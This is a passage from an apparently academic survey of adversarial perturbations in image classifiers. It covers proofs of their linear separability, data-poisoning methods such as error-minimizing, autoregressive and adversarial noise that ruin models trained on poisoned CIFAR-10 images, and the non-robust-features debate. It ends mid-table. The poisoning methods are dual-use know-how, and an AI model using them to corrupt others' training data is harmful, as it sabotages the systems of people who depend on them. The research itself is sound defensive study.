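The constants $C$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ have no stated values, so the theorem gives no numerical guarantee for CIFAR-10. The proof's bound on the probability of failure includes the term $n e^{-d/256}$, which is about 0.31 for 50,000 images of 3,072 values. Taken literally, the printed bounds could not guarantee success with a probability above 69%. However, the estimates are very loose, showing only that a quantity normally close to 1/2 exceeds 1/32. The theorem explains why perturbations should be separable, and the experiments show that they are separable at problem sizes where its guarantee is weak.

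### Why the activation pattern does not spoil the calculation

The coin-flip assumption is right that, for a fixed image, each hidden unit is equally likely to be active or inactive, independently of the others. But the weights determine which units are active, so $D_x$ is not independent of $W$. Zhang and colleagues handle this dependence by Gaussian conditioning, using a lemma from Montanari and Wu.

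Whether a hidden unit is active depends on the weighted sum $\langle w_k, x\rangle$, which measures the component of the unit's weights along the image. The weights' components in the 3,071 directions perpendicular to the image do not affect this sum. For Gaussian weights, these perpendicular components are also statistically independent of the component along the image. We can therefore fix all the weighted sums, and with them $D_x$, and still treat the perpendicular components as freshly drawn.

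Applied to the quantity in the theorem, this gives

$$a^\top W W^\top D_x a = \frac{1}{d}\,(a^\top W x)\, f(x) \;+\; a^\top \bar W \bar W^\top D_x a,$$

where $\bar W$ holds the perpendicular components. $D_x$ really is independent of $\bar W$, so the coin-flip calculation is valid for the expression that contains $\bar W$, with 3,071 dimensions instead of 3,072. The rest is the output that the network would have without ReLU, times its actual output, divided by $d$. Both outputs are around 1 in size, so for a CIFAR-10 image this amounts to a few ten-thousandths, against a total of about 1/2.

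### Networks that stay near their starting weights

Theorem 3.6 extends the result from untrained networks to a particular kind of trained network. If a network is wide enough, gradient descent can fit the training data while hardly moving the weights, because tiny changes in very many weights add up to a large change in the output. In this setting, which theorists call the neural tangent kernel regime, the network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, so training is much easier to analyze.

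Zhang and colleagues rely on a 2018 convergence theorem by Allen-Zhu, Li and Song. The theorem requires a width that grows polynomially with the number of training images. It guarantees that training changes the output weights $a$, which have a length of about 1, by a vector no longer than $1/\sqrt m$. A similar limit holds for $W$, and fewer than $m/\log^2 m$ hidden units switch between active and inactive on a given image.

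The proof then replaces the weights in $\nabla f(x)$ with the trained ones and multiplies out the terms. The result is the original quantity, which exceeds 1/32, plus corrections. The change in $W$ contributes at most about $1/\sqrt m$, the change in $a$ at most about $1/\sqrt d$, and the units that switch at most about $1/\log m$. Products of several changes are smaller still. For large enough $m$ and $d$, the corrections are too small to make the total negative.

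The separating direction is still $v = -W^\top a$ with the original random weights. A linear classifier can therefore sort the trained network's perturbations using a direction fixed before training, even though the network classifies all its training images correctly. The factor $1-s$ shrinks as the network becomes more confident, but it stays positive, so every perturbation remains on its side of the boundary.

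As with Theorem 3.1, the printed bounds are far from the sizes of real networks. With natural logarithms, $1/\log m$ drops below 1/32 only when $m$ exceeds about 8 × 10¹³. Eight hidden units are enough to bring this correction below the typical value of 1/2. That is closer to the experiments, in which a width of 4 was enough for an almost perfect fit.

### What the theorems leave out

Both theorems assume that the attacker adds the gradient itself. FGSM and PGD with an L∞ limit add only its signs, and Zhang and colleagues could not extend the proof to them because taking signs destroys the Gaussian distribution that the conditioning argument needs. A rough calculation suggests that the result should still hold. When two Gaussian vectors are at 45 degrees to each other, their coordinates have the same sign three times out of four. A vector of gradient signs would then agree with the signs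 of $W^\top a$ in about 2,304 of 3,072 places, compared with 1,536 for random signs. The standard deviation is about 24, which is much smaller than the gap between these counts. This calculation again treats the activation pattern as coin flips, so it is not a proof.

The extension to deeper networks is a more serious gap. Zhang and colleagues expect their results to hold there because deeper networks also behave like linear functions of the input near initialization. But linear separability requires the gradients of different images to have something in common, and a network can be nearly linear around every image while having a different gradient at each one.

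In deep networks, the gradients at different inputs may have very little in common. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) calculated the correlation between the gradients of an untrained ReLU network at two different inputs in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. In a plain network, the correlation halves with each layer. It is 1/2 with one hidden layer, which corresponds to the 60-degree angle found above, and less than 0.001 with ten. The calculation assumes that the layers are fully connected and that a quarter of each layer's units are active for both inputs.

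Skip connections slow this decay considerably. For a 100-layer network with skip connections and batch normalization (which rescales the signals inside the network), Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's contribution is scaled down to a tenth. They also found, using batches of 256 CIFAR-10 images, that gradients in plain convolutional networks soon lost their common structure as depth increased, while networks with skip connections still showed some at 50 layers. This may help explain why ResNet-18 behaves so much like the two-layer networks in the theory. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues got similar results with VGG11, which has eleven layers and no skip connections.

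Neither theorem covers networks that learn features, meaning that their hidden units change substantially to suit the data. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) warns that what holds for random networks may not hold for trained ones. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) similarly objects that explanations of adversarial examples based on random weights leave out the optimization that produces a trained network. Both papers are about whether adversarial examples exist, but the objection applies equally to separability. A ResNet-18 trained at a learning rate of 0.1 does learn features, and its perturbations are no longer perfectly separable.

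### Why training weakens the fit

One reason is that as the weights move far from their starting values, the random directions that all the gradients shared make up less and less of the Jacobian. Zhang and colleagues identify a second reason in the error $p - e_y$. In an untrained network the probabilities are close to uniform, so the errors differ almost only by label. A trained network already predicts the label from the image, so the error is small, and its form depends on how the network distributes the remaining probability among the other classes.

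Suppose a trained network gives a cat picture a logit of 10 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The probability of cat is then 99.87%. The coefficient of cat in the error is −0.0013, and the coefficients of the other nine classes are positive and add up to 0.0013. Dog accounts for 72% of that sum, so the perturbation is mostly $g_{\text{dog}} - g_{\text{cat}}$. For another cat picture with the dog and frog logits swapped, it would be mostly $g_{\text{frog}} - g_{\text{cat}}$. The angle between the two errors is about 46 degrees, although both pictures have the same label.

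Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, saw this effect in handwritten digits. They trained a small network on the digits and made the gradient perturbations ten times stronger than usual to make them visible. One perturbation erased the bottom right corner of a 2, making it look like a 7. Another extended a 3 into an 8. Lyu and colleagues explain such cases by an error with two large components, negative for the correct class and positive for the class the network most easily confuses with it.

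The softmax temperature offers a way to reduce the runner-up's influence. The attacker divides all the logits by a number $T$ before applying softmax, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. With $T = 10$, the cat picture's logits become 1, 0.3 and eight zeros:

| | $T = 1$ | $T = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of cat | 99.87% | 22.5% |
| Dog's share of the positive error | 72% | 14% |
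| Share of each of the other eight classes | 3.6% | 10.7% |
| Angle to the error of a cat picture with another runner-up | 46° | 3° |

If all nine wrong classes had equal shares, each would have 11%. So at the higher temperature, the error is almost the same for every cat picture and depends mainly on the label. Roth and colleagues describe the opposite limit, where the temperature approaches zero. There, the softmax output gives all the probability to one class, and the error in a targeted attack becomes the target label minus the network's current prediction.

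Zhang and colleagues tried this on ResNet-18 networks trained at a learning rate of 0.1. They computed perturbations at temperatures of 1 and 10, without changing how the networks were trained. Those computed at 10 were easier to fit, which supports the view that the form of the error contributes to the decline. The experiment does not determine how much of the decline comes from the error and how much from the changes in the weights.

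The errors are linearly separable at any temperature, because the labeled class has the only negative coefficient, so their explanation that the errors "become less separable" needs qualifying. If the Jacobian were the same for every image, a linear classifier could recover every label even from the perturbations of a very confident network. The runner-up class makes labels harder to recover only when the Jacobian varies between images. The classifier's input is then $g_{\text{dog}}(x) - g_{\text{cat}}(x)$, with both patterns changing from image to image, and it has to find what the cat images have in common. The size of the error may matter too, because raw gradients from a confident network differ in length by orders of magnitude, which could make the smallest ones hard to fit in 50 steps of L-BFGS.

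The theorems could not have shown the runner-up's effect, because they cover only two classes. With two classes, there is only one wrong class, and the error is a negative number times the label.

Targeted attacks largely avoid the problem. The attacker moves down the gradient of the loss for the target label $y'$, so the perturbation is $J(x)^\top(e_{y'} - p)$. A confident network has $p \approx e_y$, so at the start of the attack this is close to $g_{y'}(x) - g_y(x)$, and the runner-up contributes little. If the target is always the next class, all perturbations with the same target label combine the same two patterns. The error is also large, since the network assigns the target a probability near zero. This would explain why Yu and colleagues' linear classifier fitted all of the targeted perturbations but not all of the untargeted ones.

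Zhang and colleagues conjecture that adversarially trained networks keep larger errors, which would make perturbations easier to fit in much the same way as a higher temperature would. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) provides independent support for the larger errors. It examined a variety of adversarially trained networks and found them much less overconfident than normal ones, even on clean images.

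But adversarial training also changes the Jacobian. Roth and colleagues found that it makes networks significantly more linear around the data. If it also makes the gradients of different images more alike, the perturbations would be easier to fit for a reason unrelated to confidence. One could test the conjecture by raising the temperature for a normally trained network until its errors matched those of an adversarially trained one. If the linear fit were still worse for the normally trained network, confidence could not be the whole explanation.

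## What a network learns from images that carry such perturbations

A linear classifier that can sort adversarial perturbations by label may still fail on the images that carry them. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) fitted linear classifiers to both. On CIFAR-10, training accuracy was 86.5% for adversarial perturbations alone, 57.0% for the images that carried them, and 48.0% for clean images.

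### When the perturbed images are separable too

A linear classifier's score for an adversarial example is the sum of a contribution from the image and one from the perturbation:

$$\langle v, x_{\text{adv}}\rangle = \langle v, x\rangle + \eta\,\langle v, r\rangle.$$

In the random two-layer network from the proofs, with $v = -W^\top a$, the perturbation's contribution always has the right sign and is typically about η/4 in size. The image's contribution is unrelated to the label and varies from network to network with a standard deviation of about 1. With η = 1, the image's contribution is usually larger, and by a rough calculation $v$ gives about two in five adversarial examples the wrong sign.

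Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their Corollary 3.4.1 by choosing a direction that ignores the images. They take $-W^\top a$ and remove its component in the space spanned by the $n$ training images:

$$v' = -\Pi_X^{\perp} W^\top a.$$

Every training image now contributes zero, so only the perturbation affects the score. The rest of the proof works as before, with $d - n$ dimensions instead of $d$, and the quantity that has to be positive averages $(d-n)/2d$ instead of 1/2. For 1,000 images of CIFAR-10's size, that is about 0.34. The corollary requires $d$ to exceed some polynomial in $n$. With 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions, no direction is orthogonal to all of them.

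The corollary doesn't show that adding perturbations makes images easier to separate, because with so few images a linear classifier could generally fit any labels even to the clean images. Also, the direction $v'$ is perpendicular only to the training images, so a new image generally contributes to the score, and $v'$ may fail on new adversarial examples.

For datasets with more images than dimensions, Zhang and colleagues suggest a larger step, η = $d^{1/4}$. As the dimension grows, the perturbation's length relative to the image then shrinks as $d^{-1/4}$, while its contribution along $v$ grows as $d^{1/4}$. They say only that the adversarial examples "may still be linearly separable". For CIFAR-10, η would be about 7.4 and the perturbation about 5% as long as the image. By the same rough calculation, $v$ would still misclassify about one adversarial example in ten, although another direction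 might do better.

Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023 that some perturbed datasets are themselves linearly separable. Their main theorem is about the random patterns described earlier, one per class, with values of ε or −ε. If the ten patterns serve as the classifier's weights, adding a pattern to an image raises the score of its own class by $d\varepsilon^2$, or about 3.0 for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. It changes the other scores by only about 0.05, and a photograph has little in common with any of the patterns. For $N$ images in $C$ classes, the dataset is separable with a probability of at least

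$$1 - NC\left(2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/18} + e^{-d/32}\right).$$

For CIFAR-10 this bound is far below zero, so it guarantees nothing. With the same ε and number of images, it becomes positive only if each image has more than about 250,000 values, about as many as a 290-by-290-pixel color image has. The experiment in which the untrained patterns sorted all but 37 of the 50,000 images is much stronger evidence. But neither the theorem nor that experiment covers adversarial perturbations, which differ from image to image.

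### Training a deep network on perturbed images

A deep network can also learn to recognize the objects in the photographs, so it doesn't have to rely on the perturbations. To test whether it relies on them anyway, Yu and colleagues perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image, kept the correct labels, trained a new ResNet-18 on the result and evaluated it on clean images.

| Perturbation in the training images | Accuracy on clean test images |
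|---|---|
| None | 94.69% |
| NTGA | 33.29% |
| DeepConfuse | 28.77% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 19.93% |
| Synthetic noise | 13.54% |
| Adversarial perturbations | 6.25% |

Yu and colleagues made the synthetic noise without any network or photographs. They assigned each class to a different corner of a many-dimensional cube and drew random points around that corner, one for every image. They then turned each coordinate of a point into a uniform block of 8 by 8 pixels, and together the blocks formed a faint patchwork as large as the image. The patchworks within a class differ but are similar enough for a linear classifier to sort them by class. Making them took under three seconds, while making the adversarial perturbations took more than an hour.

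Yu and colleagues explain these results as shortcut learning. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in the data the model is meant for. The standard example is a network that recognizes cows by the grass they stand on and fails when the grass is missing. On this reading, the noise is so simple that the network relies on it and learns little about the objects. Clean test images contain no such noise, so little of what the network learned helps classify them.

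Results from partly perturbed training sets fit this explanation. When Yu and colleagues added adversarial perturbations to a random 90% of the images, the network reached 85.3% accuracy on clean test images. A network trained on only the clean 10% reached 82.6%, so the 45,000 perturbed images added less than three points. Zhu, Miao and colleagues perturbed only the airplanes. Their network then recognized 0.2% of clean airplanes and 95.3% of images from the other classes, presumably because it had learned to identify airplanes by their noise.

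Linear separability is not enough to make perturbations harmful in this way, although Yu and colleagues conclude that it is. The noise must also survive the changes that training makes to the images. In one of their own experiments, they generated the synthetic noise pixel by pixel instead of in blocks, which should leave it just as separable. Yet a network trained on it with the usual random crops and flips had high accuracy on clean images. A likely reason is that cropping shifts the image by a few pixels, which ruins a pattern of single pixels but leaves most of an 8-by-8 block in place.

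### Adversarial examples as training data

Adversarial perturbations did the most damage in Yu and colleagues' comparison, although a linear classifier fits untargeted ones less well than the other published kinds. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) had already found this harm in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* and explained it differently. They computed perturbations against a trained ResNet-18 and trained new networks of five architectures on the perturbed images. Accuracy on clean test images was between 6% and 11%. It was 90.5% when the training images carried random noise with the same limit of 8/255, so faint changes to training images are not harmful in themselves.

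The new ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the perturbed training images correctly but only 6.16% of their clean versions, so the clean images are like adversarial examples for this network.

According to Fowl and colleagues, a perturbation that makes a network mistake a dog for a cat contains patterns that also occur in clean pictures of cats. If the perturbed picture keeps the label "dog", a new network learns to associate those patterns with dogs. It then classifies clean pictures of cats as dogs. This would explain why its accuracy can fall below the 10% expected from guessing.

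Fowl and colleagues tested this with targeted attacks that moved every image of a class toward the same wrong class. Networks trained on these images confused the same pairs of classes, in the reverse direction. They also gave each perturbed image the label that the attacked network assigned to it, so a dog that the network classified as a cat was labeled "cat". A ResNet-18 trained on the relabeled images scored 75.69% on clean test images, compared with 6.25% with the original labels.

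The labels might also have helped by passing on what the attacked network had learned about the boundaries between classes. To check, Fowl and colleagues had the same network label photographs of house numbers, then trained a new network on those photographs and labels. The new network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was far lower.

Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise would not produce these results, because nothing in a clean cat image resembles the patchwork added to dog images. Training on either kind of perturbation lowers accuracy on clean images, but the network learns different things. The meaningless shortcut it learns from synthetic noise is missing from the test images, whereas the patterns it learns from adversarial perturbations seem to be present there and to indicate the wrong class.

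On ImageNet, untargeted perturbations reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 36.6%, and targeted ones to 1.5%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that untargeted attacks push images of many classes into a few wrong ones, so the perturbation is less predictive of the original label. A targeted attack that assigns each class its own target avoids this problem.

### Harmful perturbations that are not linearly separable

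Autoregressive perturbations show that linear separability is not necessary either, because a linear classifier fits them less well than clean images. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) fill a grid from left to right and top to bottom, computing each value as a weighted sum of the other eight values in a 3-by-3 window. The first two rows and columns are random and do not appear in the final perturbation. The weights depend on the class and the color channel.

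A small filter can detect which class's weights produced the noise. It uses one class's weights to compute the weighted sum of the eight neighbors, then subtracts the ninth value. The result is zero everywhere on noise generated with those weights, whatever the random start, but generally not on noise from another class. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used such filters to set the weights of a small convolutional network by hand, and it classified the perturbations perfectly without training.

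Zhu, Miao and colleagues measured both kinds of separability on CIFAR-10, along with the harm to a ResNet-18:

| Perturbation | Linear fit to perturbations alone | Linear fit to perturbed images | ResNet-18 on clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 48.0% | 94.5% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 99.3% | 99.4% | 24.2% |
| NTGA | 99.9% | 95.0% | 23.1% |
| Autoregressive | 42.1% | 48.1% | 17.4% |
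| Adversarial | 86.5% | 57.0% | 11.2% |

Autoregressive noise barely changes how well a linear classifier fits the images, while error-minimizing noise makes them almost perfectly linearly separable, yet autoregressive noise does more damage to the ResNet. The 95.0% for images with NTGA noise also helps resolve the earlier disagreement between 99.8% and 31.5%, since it is much closer to 99.8%.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) suggest that effective perturbations need to be simple rather than linearly separable. This fits the autoregressive noise, which is simple for a convolutional network but not for a linear classifier. It also fits the finding that synthetic noise failed without blocks. But "simple" is much vaguer than "linearly separable", and the suggestion is hard to test without a measure of simplicity.

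### What else the network learns

A network that scores 10% on clean images may still have learned something about them. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on perturbed images, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images. If the frozen layers compute useful features, the new last layer can use them. A network with random starting weights gave a baseline accuracy of 36.0%.

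| Perturbation during training | Best accuracy after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 36.0% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 39.6% |
| Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise | 43.3% |
| NTGA | 57.1% |
| Autoregressive | 58.7% |
| One random pattern per class | 66.8% |
| Adversarial | 70.0% |

These figures are slightly inflated, because each is the highest test accuracy among networks saved at different points in training. They also don't show that perturbed images are good training data. Fowl and colleagues trained a whole network to 82.3% with the same number of clean images and no perturbed ones. Still, the better results are so far above the baseline that the networks must have learned more than a shortcut.

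With autoregressive noise or one random pattern per class, the network's features were most useful early in training and then deteriorated, as if it had begun to learn from the photographs before switching to the noise. With adversarial perturbations, the features kept improving until the end of training, even while accuracy on clean images was below 10%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues think this is because the perturbations contain features that networks use for classification. This agrees with Fowl and colleagues' explanation that the network learns useful patterns but associates them with the wrong classes.

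Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut. They fitted a linear classifier to the perturbed images, deleted the ten directions it used from every image, and trained a ResNet-18 on what remained. Accuracy on clean images rose from 10.0% to 90.4% for one random pattern per class, and from 25.8% to 88.0% for Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise, so the harmful signal in these two cases was evidently linear. Accuracy rose only from 8.0% to 14.7% for adversarial perturbations, and did not rise at all for autoregressive noise.

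The classifier was fitted to photographs with the perturbations added, and its weights looked much like those of a classifier fitted to clean images. Its weights therefore probably did not capture the directions that separate the perturbations, so the experiment does not show that networks ignore the linearly separable part of adversarial perturbations. A better test would be to delete the directions of a classifier fitted to the perturbations alone, though only someone who has the clean images could run it.

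### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) still calls Yu and colleagues' account predominant, but looks for an explanation in the loss landscape (how the loss varies with the network's weights). Two papers from 2026 disagree about how much linearity matters.

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) extends the linear account by computing perturbations using only a linear classifier. The method aims to make the classifier predict the label from the perturbation alone and extract as little as possible from the altered photograph. It takes about 40 seconds for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 trained on the resulting images reaches 12.8% accuracy on clean ones.

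Liu and colleagues also tested whether a network classifies by the perturbation or by the photograph. They added perturbations from randomly chosen training images to clean test images and checked how often the network's prediction matched the perturbation's label. It matched in 96.4% of cases for their own method and 99.5% for autoregressive noise, which is strong evidence for a shortcut. The figure was only 18.0% for a variant of error-minimizing noise designed to withstand adversarial training, so not every harmful perturbation determines the prediction on its own. They list several other kinds of perturbation with high accuracy, but adversarial perturbations are not among them.

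More broadly, they claim that harmful perturbations make deep networks behave more like linear ones. They measure linearity by how much a network's accuracy drops under FGSM, since that attack works best when the loss is nearly linear around an image. An FGSM step of 1/255 lowered accuracy by 44 points for a network trained with perturbations in half of its images, compared with 28 points for one trained on clean images. All eight kinds of perturbation they tested made the drop larger.

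This is indirect evidence at best. A network that relies on faint patterns will be easy to fool with faint changes, whether or not it has become more linear. Autoregressive noise, which a linear classifier can hardly learn, also produced one of the largest increases at that step size. If linearization came from the network copying a linear rule, this noise would be expected to produce a small increase.

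Zhu, Miao and colleagues reject linear separability as the main explanation, noting that these perturbations harm linear classifiers the least. Error-minimizing noise lowers a linear classifier's accuracy on clean test images from 39.1% to 32.1%, but a ResNet-18's from 94.5% to 24.2%. Across nine kinds of perturbation, they also found almost no rank correlation between the damage to a ResNet-18 and the linear separability of the perturbations (0.03, where 1 would mean the same order on both measures), and only a weak one when they measured the separability of the perturbed images instead (0.28).

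They propose mutual information instead, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They compare the features that a trained network computes from a clean image with those it computes from the perturbed version. The less the two sets of features have in common, the worse the network does on clean images, with a rank correlation of 0.78. That figure includes harmless random noise, which the other two correlations leave out. Without the noise, their published numbers give a correlation of 0.70 for the same nine perturbations.

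All nine perturbations are very harmful, so these correlations can only show what distinguishes the most harmful from the less harmful. They cannot show whether separability helps make a perturbation harmful at all. Mutual information may also be more a description of the failure than its cause, because a network that relies on the perturbation will compute different features when the perturbation is missing, whatever caused that reliance.

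Zhu, Miao and colleagues used their idea to design a new kind of perturbation that makes the features of images in the same class as similar as possible. It reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.95%, the lowest in their comparison. A linear classifier fitted these perturbations with 99.9% accuracy, although the method does not optimize for linear separability.

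## Non-robust features and the experiments behind them

Fowl and colleagues' explanation works only if adversarial perturbations contain patterns that also occur in clean images. Ilyas and colleagues had already argued in 2019 that they do. They formally defined such patterns and designed an experiment to look for them.

### The definitions, with numbers

The definitions are for two classes, with labels $y$ of +1 and −1. A feature $f$, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data, is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

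$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho.$$

The left-hand side is the feature's correlation with the label. It is 0 for a feature unrelated to the label and 1 for a feature that always equals the label. If the correlation is negative, $-f$ is useful instead.

To test robustness, an attacker picks the worst perturbation δ for each image from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$, such as all perturbations within an L2 limit. The feature is γ-robustly useful if a correlation of at least γ remains:

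$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero, but does not meet the second for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can therefore push the correlation below zero, so that on balance the feature indicates the wrong class. If the attack can only weaken the correlation without making it negative, the feature still counts as robust.

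*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task with both robust and non-robust features. The first input value equals the label $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other values is drawn from a Gaussian with mean η$y$ and variance 1. If there are 10,000 of these Gaussian values and η is 0.03, any one of them has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But their average has a mean of 0.03$y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is almost always right.

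Suppose an attacker can change every value by up to 0.06, which is twice η. The first value might drop from 1 to 0.94, which hardly matters. But the mean of the noisy values moves from 0.03$y$ to −0.03$y$, exactly as if they came from the other class.

| | First value | Average of the 10,000 noisy values |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 99.9% |
| Correlation with the label | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Correlation under attack | 0.84 | −0.95 |
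| Accuracy under attack | 95% | 0.1% |

Without an attack, the non-robust feature predicts the label better than the robust one, so a classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on it. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on this task has at most 19% accuracy under such an attack.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) found something similar in real photographs, using linear features that tell trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. Fine-grained patterns were less useful and less robust than coarse ones. No single pattern was clearly both useful and fragile, but the sum of many weak, fragile patterns was.

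Goh also found a flaw in the definition of useful, non-robust features. For example, a robust feature might have a correlation of 0.90 with the label, or 0.84 under attack, and a second feature might be unrelated to the label but easy for an attacker to shift by 3. Their sum, rescaled to a variance of 1, has a correlation of 0.64, which falls to about −1.5 under attack. The sum meets the definition, although all its information about the label comes from the robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition includes such mixtures but argue that their main experiment excludes them.

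### The relabeling experiment

The experiment starts with a network trained normally on clean images. For a picture of a cat, Ilyas and colleagues choose a target label, say "deer", and compute a perturbation that makes the network classify the picture as a deer. They add the perturbation to the picture and label the result "deer", though a person would still see a cat. They do this to the whole training set, then train a new network from scratch on the altered images and their new labels, and test it on clean, correctly labeled images.

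That last step distinguishes this test from measuring the accuracy of linear classifiers on held-out perturbations. The clean test images contain no perturbation, so the new network can't use a trace left by the target label to classify them. It can do well only if what it learned from the perturbations also occurs in clean images of the right class.

For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with 100 PGD steps and an L2 limit of 0.5. That is less than a third of the length of a perturbation that moves every value by 8/255. They chose the targets in two ways:

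- With random targets, they drew each image's target from all ten classes, so the object in the picture is no guide to its new label.
- With the fixed rule, the target is always the next class, $y + 1$, as in Zhang and colleagues' targeted attacks. The object predicts the new label perfectly, but it predicts the wrong class on the test images.

They ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet too, which sorts some of ImageNet's classes into nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects.

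| Training images | Clean test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score about 10%. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learned only to recognize the objects would label every cat a deer and score close to zero. To get 43.7%, the new network must have learned patterns from the perturbations that outweighed what it learned from the objects. The fixed rule also tests whether Goh's mixtures explain the result. An attack on a mixed feature changes only its useless part, so the robust part would stay associated with the wrong label and the new network would fail on clean images.

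Ilyas and colleagues checked this interpretation by also scoring the fixed-rule network against shifted labels, so that "deer" counted as the right answer for a clean image of a cat. It scored 16.2%, compared with 43.7% on the correct labels. They then repeated the experiment with perturbations computed against an adversarially trained network, which should make little use of non-robust features. The network trained on these new images scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it had learned to recognize the objects but give them the wrong labels. A small perturbation rarely changes a robust network's answer, so the images contained little besides the original objects that could predict their new labels.

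The results also held on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers later collected to imitate the original. Networks trained with random targets scored 55% on it, and those trained with the fixed rule scored 44%. The effect therefore probably doesn't depend on quirks of the original test set.

Finally, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images made with the ResNet-50. The architectures that classified clean images more accurately after this training were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled more often when they were trained normally. We would expect this if adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks use the same non-robust features, though with only five architectures the trend is rough.

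The journal Distill invited other researchers to test the paper's claims. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of them began as skeptics, reimplemented the relabeling experiment independently, and found that it worked. Both also looked for ways the experiment could be misleading.

### Robust features in the perturbations

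Goh was one of the two. With random targets, a new network might still learn from robust features, because a perturbation can contain small amounts of them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in their reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If an attack can change the feature by only 0.1, the feature is robust, because that is far too little to turn a cat's value into a dog's.

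Random labels start out uncorrelated with this feature, but the attack moves every image 0.1 toward its new label, which creates a correlation of 0.1. A classifier that learns even a small positive weight on the feature from this correlation will classify every clean cat and dog correctly. Under the fixed rule, a cat labeled "dog" still has a value of 0.9. The feature then has a correlation of −0.9 with the new label, and a classifier that uses it will misclassify clean images.

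To measure this leakage, Goh (2019, *Robust Feature Leakage*) trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 to be robust and used its ten class scores as features. Because these features are linear, Goh could calculate exactly how much a perturbation can change them. For at least 80% of test images, no perturbation with an L2 norm up to 0.25 would change the classifier's answer. Goh then trained a new linear classifier on the relabeled images, using only these ten features, and tested it on clean images.

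It scored 23.5% with random targets and 6.8% with the fixed rule. So robust features do leak into the random-target images, and the true leakage may be larger because Goh looked only at linear features. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the figure for Restricted ImageNet; the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. With either total, the comparison shows that the leaked features were available, but not how much the deep network relied on them. Leakage may also explain the 25.2% that Ilyas and colleagues got with random targets and an adversarially trained network.

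Goh found no leakage with the fixed rule and concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7%. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed rule partly to prevent leakage. Later work doesn't always use the fixed rule. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the relabeling experiment on five medical image datasets using only random targets, so leaked robust features could explain some of the accuracy they reported.

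Another objection is that the perturbations may be unnecessary. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a ResNet-18 for two epochs, used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabeled images scored 49.7% on clean test images. Wallace concludes that the relabeling experiment is a form of distillation, in which one network's answers, even wrong ones, transfer what it has learned to a new network. Engstrom and colleagues agree, provided that the networks are transferring features. They argue that a second network could not learn to classify clean images from the first network's mistakes if those mistakes had nothing to do with useful features.

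### Perturbations that teach nothing about clean images

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, the other skeptic's contribution, constructs perturbations from which a new network learns nothing useful. An ordinary targeted attack that turns a dog into an airplane may make the picture a little bluer, since airplanes usually appear against the sky. That change would also push other networks toward "airplane". To avoid such changes, Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18s on the same data from different random starting weights. The attack then looks for a perturbation that lowers

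$$\ell_0(x+\delta,\, y') + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \ell_i(x+\delta,\, y),$$

where $\ell_0$ is the loss of the attacked network and $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_{10}$ are those of the other ten. The first term pulls the attacked network toward the target label, and the second keeps the others on the original label.

Nakkiran compared this attack with ordinary PGD, using an L∞ limit of 8/255 and an L2 limit of 2.5. Neither attack had access to the "fresh" network in the table. The last two columns show the results when Nakkiran repeated the relabeling experiment with the fixed rule.

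| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a fresh network | Relabeling: accuracy on correct labels | Relabeling: accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
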